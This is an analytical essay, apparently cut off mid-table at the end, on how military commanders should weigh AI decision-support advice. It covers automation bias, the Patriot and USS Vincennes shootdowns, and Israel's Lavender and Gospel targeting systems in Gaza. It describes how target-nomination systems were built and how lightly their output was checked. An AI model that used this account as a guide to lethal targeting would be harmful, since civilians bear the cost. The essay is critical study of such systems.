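# Professional scepticism towards AI advice in military command

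## Command, accountability and machine advice

Armed forces use decision support systems, which are software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans, and whose output a person may accept or reject. One example is the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that Palantir builds for the US military to combine data and support targeting and command. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) traces American interest in automated data processing for command back to at least the 1960s. It also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, a decade-long programme that the Pentagon's research agency started in the 1980s to develop AI that would help commanders make sense of a battle.

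Commanders remain answerable for what their forces do, whatever software they use. But an officer can hold the right to decide, sign every order, and still have very little influence on the choice. The drift of decision authority is the gradual shift of the real choice from the commander to the system and its workflow, while the commander keeps formal authority. Officers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting machine advice that is better than their own judgement, and measures to prevent one mistake can easily make the other worse.

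### How a headquarters decides

A headquarters consists of a commander and a staff, the officers who collect information, work out options and write the orders. US Army staffs plan by a fixed sequence called the military decision-making process. An older US Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists its seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action (the alternative plans a staff puts to its commander), analysing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing orders.

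A brigade might receive an order to seize a river crossing within two days. The staff gathers maps, intelligence reports and the higher headquarters' plan, and the commander decides how much of that time planning may take. During mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, which forces the brigade has and what is still unknown. Intelligence officers study the enemy, the ground, the weather and the civilians in the area, and the commander decides which facts he or she most needs. The staff then drafts perhaps three plans: storm the bridge, ford the river upstream, or land troops behind the defenders. It tests each plan against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends it back, and the staff turns the decision into orders for the battalions.

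Targeting happens alongside this planning. A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a system, to attack something. Other people are supposed to vet and approve it before anyone fires.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes two practices that matter a good deal when software does some of the staff's work. While the staff analyses the mission, the commander makes a separate analysis and can check the staff's work against it. The staff also writes down the criteria for judging courses of action before drafting any, which makes it harder to choose criteria that suit a favourite plan.

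Staffs do not always work this way. Units short of time often skip whole steps, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that most trainers at the Army's combat training centres think this often harms the mission. Early mistakes also cause more trouble as planning goes on. Eight years later, *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduced a new handbook meant to reverse poor planning trends observed in exercises. A fair comparison is therefore between machine advice and the work of a tired staff that skips steps, which is a lower standard than the process described in the manuals.

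### Authority, influence and accountability

Authority is the right to decide. Influence is whatever shapes the decision, and accountability is the duty to answer for it afterwards. In its 2019 doctrine on command and control, the U.S. Army ties authority and accountability to one person: an individual commands, and a headquarters does not. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates, but they stay accountable for everything that their command does or fails to do. (The law adds command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces which they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish.)

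Influence over an order has never belonged to the commander alone. The Army quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who supposed that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name during the war but said he had written none of them, because he always had someone who could do it better. The one part he drafted himself was the intention, the short paragraph that states what the commander wants to achieve. By Slim's standard, a commander who lets software draft the rest of an order delegates no more than a good general did.

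The reply to Slim has to be about what a commander can find out. A staff officer can explain why the plan avoids the ford, and a commander who has worked with that officer for a year knows when to press for more. The assessments and probabilities behind an AI recommendation may stay hidden from the commander, as the philosopher Thomas Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. The recommendation can then influence her without her being able to examine the basis for it.

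### Where the system enters

The essay in E-International Relations treats a decision as the output of a process and compares that process to a recipe, in which swapping nutmeg for chilli powder changes the dinner, whoever eats it. On this view, requiring a human to approve the final step protects less than it seems to, because most of the process is over by then. In the example of the brigade at the river, the decision can change at four points.

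The system gathers reports from drones, radios and patrols, and shows the commander only those that pass its filters. If it drops a faint report of mines at the ford, she will weigh three plans carefully without taking the mines into account, even though nobody has overruled her. She can ask for the provenance of any item on the screen (where it came from, how old it is, and what people or software did to it), but she has no obvious reason to ask about an item that never appeared.

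Ranking also influences the choice through the goal that the designers gave the system. Simpson's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. The margin hardly matters in Go, but at the river, a system that ranks plans by the probability of holding the crossing at dawn may put first the plan with the most casualties, even if the commander would have given up a percentage point of probability to reduce them. If the staff adopts the system's ranking, it also adopts the system's criteria in place of those it listed during mission analysis.

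Software that drafts three plans in ten minutes leaves the staff hours to look for flaws in them, unless the higher headquarters starts to expect an answer in twenty minutes. Whoever sets the deadline, not the software, determines which happens. Simpson imagines an extreme case in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for any of them in the sense that would justify blaming her for a mistake, because she has neither the time nor the awareness of the situation to make an informed choice.

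The default is whatever happens if nobody objects. American planners already use something close to it. They mark "decision points" in advance, moments at which they expect the commander to choose, and list the responses in a table called a decision support matrix. For example, if the enemy reserve moves south, the brigade commits its own reserve. The E-International Relations essay describes these tables and cites some scholars' concern that they can make command rigid, even with humans monitoring the conditions. If software monitors them instead, announces that a condition holds and queues up the order, the commander has to act to stop the plan, where before she had to act to start it. The prospect of blame also affects whether she lets the default stand, though it is hard to know in which direction. An officer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will have to explain herself.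 Yet Simpson observes that a commander who follows her own judgement against a strange recommendation can defend herself by the accepted wisdom of her profession.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes much the same mechanisms as weapons. She argues that AI can filter information, sequence options and speed up commitment, and so narrow what an adversary can choose. She is writing about enemy commanders, but AI could narrow the choices of commanders on one's own side in the same way.

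Simpson draws a more radical conclusion than most writers. If an armed force has tested and authorised a system, he argues, responsibility for bad advice falls mainly on the people and institutions that authorised it, and a commander who used it as instructed deserves neither blame nor praise. He adds that commanders have a duty to follow the advice when the armed force knows that it serves the campaign better and puts fewer people at risk. He compares the commander to a doctor using a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors. Once the doctor has confirmed that the system suits the case, she has little left to do except accept its answer. U.S. Army doctrine does not allow this transfer of responsibility, and Annett holds that faster machines do not lessen human accountability.

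Simpson's argument works if one can know that the advice is better, and he himself gives the main reason to doubt this. A force can test its systems in training, but not against its actual enemy, and the enemy adapts, so a system's good record may not hold a few months later. Someone on the spot has to judge whether the current situation still resembles those in which the system performed well, and this is a large part of what remains for the commander to be sceptical about.

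### What auditors mean by scepticism

Auditors check accounts that other people have prepared, and have had to define how much to believe. *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines professional scepticism as an attitude with three parts: a questioning mind, alertness to signs that error or fraud may have distorted the accounts, and "a critical assessment of audit evidence". The board's staff repeat the definition unchanged in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025). Applied to command, professional scepticism is a trained habit of questioning evidence, noticing signs of error and checking the evidence before relying on it.

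Much of the auditor's practice also applies to military command. ISA 200 tells auditors to watch for evidence that contradicts other evidence, and to ask whether there is enough of it when a large sum rests on a single document of a type that is easy to forge. An intelligence officer can ask the same about a target nomination that rests on one intercepted call. Auditors put most effort where they expect errors, and they record their important judgements so that an experienced outsider could follow them. They also use automated tools, which the IAASB's staff accept can sharpen scepticism, for example by picking out unusual trends in large data sets, but do not replace it.

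The revised fraud standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, drops an earlier reference to the auditor's experience of management's honesty, because the board wants auditors to start each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". An officer who has received fifty sound recommendations in a row from an AI system could benefit from the same advice. But that record is also the best available guide to how far to trust the system. It is sensible to use the record to decide how closely to examine the next recommendation, and then to judge that recommendation on its own evidence.

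Other parts of the auditor's position do not apply to military staff. An auditor must be independent of the company under audit, whereas a staff officer who questions a target nomination works for the commander who wants the target, inside the force that bought the system. Auditors also have more time. Under ISA 200, difficulty, time and cost do not by themselves excuse an auditor from a check that has no alternative, although the board concedes that information loses value with age and that nobody can pursue everything. The U.S. Army warns its commanders that waiting for perfect intelligence may increase the risk or close a window of opportunity. An auditor who cannot get enough assurance can also decline to give an opinion, or resign. The brigade commander has no equivalent option, because leaving the crossing alone is also a decision that may lead to deaths.

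Auditing also differs from command in the mistakes it guards against. ISA 200 defines "audit risk" as the risk of passing accounts that are materially wrong. It excludes the risk of the opposite mistake, condemning sound accounts, and calls that risk ordinarily insignificant. In war that risk is significant, because a rejected target nomination may have been for a rocket launcher that fires that evening. A commander who adopted the auditor's habits unchanged would overlook the danger of rejecting sound advice.

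### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is reliance on automated advice beyond what its accuracy warrants. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, stresses that this bias can persist even when contrary evidence is in plain view, and that putting a person in the loop does not eliminate it. The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, a system labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher, and the analyst approves the strike despite having a photograph of the lorry's hay bales open in another window. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, an enemy column crosses the edge of the map without triggering an alert, and the watch officer, who has stopped scanning that sector, misses it.

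Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol shows how this could happen. The program played a move, move 37, that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. The professional Fan Hui, who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad, but later commentators credited it with winning the game. Simpson suggests that if AlphaGo had only been advising a human player, the human would probably have refused the move. Fan Hui's surprise did not show whether the move was good, because a bad move would have surprised him in the same way. A commander surprised by a recommendation has the same problem, and cannot replay the battle to find out whether the advice was right.

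Calibrated trust lies between the two, and means relying on a system according to how accurate it is on the task at hand. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, treats trust in a machine as a set of expectations about its performance, with no assumption about its motives, and calls for commanders who know enough about their systems both to work with them and to challenge them. Calibrated trust sometimes means not intervening. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots the Navy instructs not to touch the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches closely and stays responsible. But a catapult launch is much the same task every time and no enemy is trying to deceive the computer,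 so learning to trust it teaches someone very little about whether to trust a target list.

### An illustrative count

The cost of each error is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are invented. A system produces N target nominations, of which a share a is correct. Reviewers catch a share d of the wrong nominations and mistakenly reject a share r of the correct ones. There are N(1−a) wrong nominations, and the reviewers let through the share 1−d of them, so:

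wrong nominations approved = N(1−a)(1−d)

correct nominations lost = N·a·r

Let N be 1,000 and a be 0.9, which gives 900 correct nominations and 100 wrong ones.

| | Light review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong nominations caught (d) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of correct nominations rejected (r) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 80 | 20 |
| Correct nominations lost | 18 | 90 |
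| All errors | 98 | 110 |
| Wrong share of everything approved | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Reviewers who check lightly make fewer mistakes in total. A headquarters that scored reviewers by their percentage of right answers would reward those who approve four out of every five wrong targets. That is a good reason not to score them this way, because wrongly approving a target differs in kind from wrongly rejecting one. A wrong approval may waste a bomb on an empty field, or the bomb may hit a school, as a strike in Minab did in February 2026.

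Moving from light to strict review prevents 60 wrong approvals but loses 72 more correct targets, or 1.2 for each wrong approval prevented. Strict review is worth it if a wrong approval is more than 1.2 times as bad as a lost target, and most people would put that ratio far higher where civilians live nearby. The tradeoff also depends on the system's accuracy, a. If a is 0.99 and the reviewers are unchanged, strict review prevents 6 wrong approvals and loses about 79 more correct targets, or roughly 13 for each. If a is 0.7, it loses fewer than one correct target for every three wrong approvals prevented. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on both the system and the setting, and a commander who is equally sceptical of every system, in deserts and cities alike, will sometimes be too sceptical or not sceptical enough.

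Rejecting more nominations does not in itself show skill. Reviewers who rejected a random tenth of nominations would have d and r both at 0.1, and would approve 90 wrong targets while losing 90 correct ones. Review helps when d is higher than r, and that gap comes from knowledge, evidence and time to look. If the system produced 5,000 nominations instead of 1,000 and light review stayed as good as it was, wrong approvals would rise from 80 to 400 with no change in any percentage. With the same number of reviewers, each nomination would get less time, so d would more likely fall.

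The formulas omit errors of omission, since N counts only what somebody nominated. They also require the headquarters to know its own d and r, which it mostly won't. After a wrong strike, someone may examine the site and report what was there. But when a reviewer turns down a correct nomination, there is nothing to examine, so a staff can lose good targets for months without anyone noticing.

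## Patriot batteries in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

After two air defence accidents that predate modern AI, investigators were able to recover what the machine showed its operators and compare it with what they did next. In the Iraq war of 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft after misclassifying them. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving at them, although the ship's Aegis system recorded it climbing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the cases as opposite errors, with too much trust in the machine in the Patriot case and too little in the Vincennes case. That description fits Patriot fairly well but the Vincennes rather badly.

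### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

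The RAF held a board of inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. A jet descending towards a runway without a working transponder met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

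The crew did check whether the aircraft was friendly, but a hidden fault and other people's mistakes had made the check nearly worthless. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, which the cockpit did not always show, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedure for returning without it. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

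The Army had also trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi weapons or to spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been very dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

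Whether a crew should wait depends on what share of its alarms are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 friendly flights pass a battery during a campaign and 1% of them have a dead transponder. If the broad criteria fit one in ten of those 20 silent aircraft, the battery gets two false alarms. If the enemy also fires one real anti-radiation missile at it, two of the crew's three alarms are friendly aircraft, even though IFF works 99% of the time. Criteria that fitted only one silent aircraft in a hundred would cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.2. A crew that has drilled only against real threats has no way to learn this ratio, and it cannot change the criteria during a one-minute engagement.

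The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The inquiry found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Five of its eight contributory factors concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped, trained and directed the battery. A crew that correctly follows such rules is mostly carrying out a decision that other people made months earlier.

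In the other shootdown, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Patriot was involved in a third friendly fire incident during the invasion, when one of its batteries was mistaken for an enemy missile site.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's summary of its report, the board blamed a series of human and machine failures, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. It also found that the Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode for speed. The system then fires unless somebody stops it, and Army guidance from 2002 made this mode the default.

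In some of the 2003 incidents, though, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which it picked out the threats and a person had to approve the shot, and the person did approve it. John Hawley, who had studied the training of Patriot crews for the Army Research Laboratory, concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice "a fully automated system". In a 2006 study, Hawley and Anna Mares criticised air defence training for its "rote drills" and its neglect of judgement. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. Another researcher, Mary Cummings, called the result "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

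Hawley's diagnosis is convincing about the Army as an organisation, but it is harder to apply to the crew at the console on 22 March. They had a symbol on a screen, no reply from the aircraft's transponder, and a minute to decide. Even a very sceptical crew would have had little information with which to question the system. Uncritical trust mattered most in earlier decisions, when officers accepted a worldwide definition of a missile for a war against one country and sent a battery to that war without its communications equipment.

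### What Aegis recorded about Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655, an Airbus carrying some 290 people to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, displays and missiles, tracked the airliner throughout its seven-minute flight.

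Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, and the results appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The times below are approximate and in GMT.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft, 47 nautical miles away | Begin tracking it; radio warnings follow |
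| 06:50 | IFF Mode III, code 6760, and no other mode | Announce an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Aircraft closing, 28 miles away | Tell headquarters that they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 to 06:54 | Still climbing | Report that it is descending and speeding up; captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Missiles hit |

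The Vincennes crew's belief that the Airbus was an F-14 came from a momentary reading on one instrument. As the Airbus took off, the sailor in charge of identification aimed an IFF interrogator at the Bandar Abbas area, and it showed Mode II, code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was not transmitting in Mode II, and the reading may well have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The interrogator picks up signals from a set distance and does not follow a moving aircraft unless the operator adjusts it by hand, and the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far. The reading never recurred, but from then on the air defence team was convinced that it was watching an F-14. One officer suggested that it was a commercial aircraft, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

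The reported descent is harder to explain. In the last half minute, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, when his own console would have been showing a steady climb. Three others agreed with him, although Fogarty's team could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. Two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack discards the data that do not fit. The captain's chief adviser on air threats did not look at the numbers on the console in front of him before passing the report on as fact. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

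Captain Rogers was in a poor position to catch the mistake. He was watching the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The large screens he relied on could not display altitude in real time. He did not normally use his own numerical read-out because he thought his operators read theirs better. Fogarty's team could not extract data from the display system, so the account of what each officer could see is partly inferred.

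Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, had ignored every warning and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crowe also doubted that the F-14 label had changed much, since the contact would otherwise have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile".

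Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it also points to a default set by internal directives, which told crews in US forces in the Gulf to label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Under that rule, an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was assumed to be an enemy until something showed otherwise. Crist ordered a correction, according to an endorsement in the US Department of Defense file.

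Experience also gave crews reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. In the week ending 13 July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre alone. Airliners were common but ships rarely challenged them, so a crew that judged by its past challenges would greatly underestimate the chance that an aircraft was an airliner.

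### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) present the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their source is the 2024 report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who make nearly the same claim about the identification and cite a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*.

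The 1988 investigation supports only part of this. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's climb, course and Mode III code, but these measurements did not identify it. The code proved little by itself, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes flew along airline routes. The crew had entered the "F-14" identity into the system. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Even the automatic identification that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe sorts tracks into categories such as friend, unknown and hostile.

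Crowe is not a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, while Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. But the finding about Aegis does not depend on Crowe, because it agrees with the technical analysts' reading of the tapes.

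"Rejected" is also misleading, because a person has to notice an output before rejecting it. The adviser on air threats never looked at the altitude, and he relied on colleagues he had worked with and found reliable. The earlier mistake looks more like trusting an instrument too much, because the crew accepted one IFF reading without establishing which aircraft it came from. The Vincennes is therefore weak evidence that officers reject good machine advice, and even a crew told to trust Aegis more would have had no advice from it to follow.

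A glance at the read-out would have shown that the reported descent was false. Crowe was surely right to object that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, but he still recommended that the officers in charge of air defence confirm important reports, particularly any that change the picture just before the captain fires. This selective checking is sensible because it takes only a second or two and covers the number most likely to lead to deaths if it is wrong.

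### Army and Navy habits of trust

Patriot and Aegis offer similar levels of automation. In both, operators can identify each track by hand, let the system assign identities, let it pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army and Navy nonetheless instilled different habits in their crews. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its Patriot crews to react. The Navy gave several qualified sailors the job of identifying an aircraft, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and warned them that the equipment might be wrong. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told officers that a missing IFF reply might mean broken equipment, and to put as many air units as possible on the contact.

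The comparison shows that an armed force, rather than the technology, determines how far people trust a system, through the default mode it chooses, the number of people who look at a track and what it rewards in training. The comparison is weaker as an explanation of these particular accidents. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes fired, so it may reflect lessons from the shootdown rather than the habits that led to it. There are also too few accidents to separate the effect of training from other differences, including a sea battle in one case and missing radios in the other.

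The Navy taught its people to doubt the instrument, but its default when doubt remained was still to treat the contact as hostile. According to the same manual, if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A naval officer who followed this advice and a Patriot crew in 2003 would have treated a silent aircraft in much the same way, which undermines the contrast between them.

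### What changed, and whether it worked

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added three. He wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, a cockpit warning in the Tornado for every kind of IFF failure, and better coordination of airspace. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing them. The IFF measures address a cause the board was sure about, because it had concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the shootdown. They do not address the habits of Patriot crews, which were for the US Army to fix. The board could only ask British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up.

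After the Vincennes, Crist ordered the correction to the labelling rule and suggested a programme to study stress in ships' control rooms. Crowe recommended a formal process for designating targets, a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and more work on the displays generally. Later Navy research on decisions under stress also pointed to the Aegis interface and to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they believe. Crist gave the adviser who had not checked the altitude a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe argued that the adviser was not culpable and that such a letter could hardly stay private after so much publicity, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

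It is much harder to tell whether any of this made crews better at questioning what they saw or heard. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing two decades after the Patriot shootdowns, credit both services with long successful use of their systems but give no before-and-after measure of how crews handle false alarms. A long run without another accident is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because accidents like these are rare. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be a 61% chance of a decade without one even with no reform. Halving the rate would raise that chance only to 78%. The services would learn more from simulator results. An instructor can include friendly aircraft with dead transponders in a drill and compare how many crews shoot down before and after the training changes.

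## Target recommendations in Gaza, 2023 to 2024

Nobody outside the Israeli military can check accounts of the software it used to find targets in Gaza against recorded data, the way Rear Admiral Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's testimony against the ship's tapes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that most public information about Lavender, the most disputed of these systems, still comes from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the analysts' most serious claims.

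Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings, tunnels and other structures to attack. The IDF used both in the war that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240.

### From data to nomination

The IDF's targeting directorate builds up a "bank" of targets before a war so that commanders do not run short once fighting starts, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. Dwoskin (2024) reports that analysts used to fill the bank slowly because they had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, her investigation for The Washington Post, draws on documents and interviews with more than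 a dozen people, many of them unnamed.

Gospel speeds up the search for targets by running hundreds of algorithms on intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. It produces coordinates of suspected military sites. One algorithm looks in satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as the IDF's chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

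In a post of 2 November 2023, the IDF confirmed that Gospel gives a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it to soldiers in the field, as OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported. A press release of the same date, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, described the goal as a "complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person". A closer match could mean that the software has improved or that analysts have stopped disagreeing with it, and only a separate check of the targets can show which has happened.

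The best evidence about Lavender that does not depend on unnamed sources is a lecture and a book, both of which Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In the lecture, in February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Yossi Sariel published the book under a pen name in 2021, the year he took command of the unit. It describes a very similar "target machine".

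The lecturer's method was positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier without confirmed examples of non-militants. The classifier gets a list of people whom the military already considers militants, and a much larger population whose status is unknown. It finds features that are more common on the list than outside it, and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the people on the list. Sariel's examples include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and changing phones or addresses often. A new address is weak evidence of militancy in a war that has driven most people from their homes. Officers then choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

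Because the data contain no confirmed civilians, they cannot show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant. Human Rights Watch concludes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This slightly overstates the problem, since an army can have analysts check a sample of the results by hand, although the error rate they find will depend on whom they count as a militant.

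### What six intelligence officers described

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Fortune (2024) reported that the two outlets shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage was not independent confirmation.

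In earlier wars, the officers said, the IDF bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each man's rank, address and whereabouts. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. This meant tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen, too many for staff to investigate each one. About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved its general use. From then on, officers were to treat Lavender's answer almost as an order and were not required to look at the raw intelligence. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people.

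A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. This check would catch none of those, so the share of wrong nominations caught (d in the earlier illustrative count) would be close to zero for the most common error.

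Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Two of the officers said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The officers gave reasons for some of these practices. One argued that a junior militant did not merit an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that he too had lost people on 7 October. His comparison deserves some weight, because a grieving officer may judge badly. But grieving officers could still set the threshold and the civilian limit that the software would apply.

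The accounts do not fully agree. The army approved general use about two weeks into the war, yet an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both are right, general use and the mass bombing overlapped very little. The list had 37,000 people on it, but nobody has published how many of them the IDF attacked.

### The IDF's reply

In an official account first published in June 2024 and updated since, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF says a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF says its procedures also require a separate assessment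 of expected civilian harm for each strike, which would rule out a fixed allowance of civilian harm for a whole category of targets.

In its response to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, unless the tool described there was not the one in use by October. Interviews that the New York Times conducted with nine Israeli and American officials also cast doubt on the denial. The newspaper found that Israel had used AI to create lists of potential targets for airstrikes, according to Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

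An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, defends the IDF by arguing that it uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, with corroboration and legal review afterwards. This defence is good if the later stages use fresh evidence, but much weaker if the reviewers see mainly what the software selected. They may then not ask about what it left out, just as the brigade commander at the river never asked about the mines.

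The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be accurate. The one exception is the IDF's statement to +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually, which contradicts the officers' account of what happened.

### How long the checks took

| Account | Check on a person marked by Lavender | Basis |
|---|---|---|
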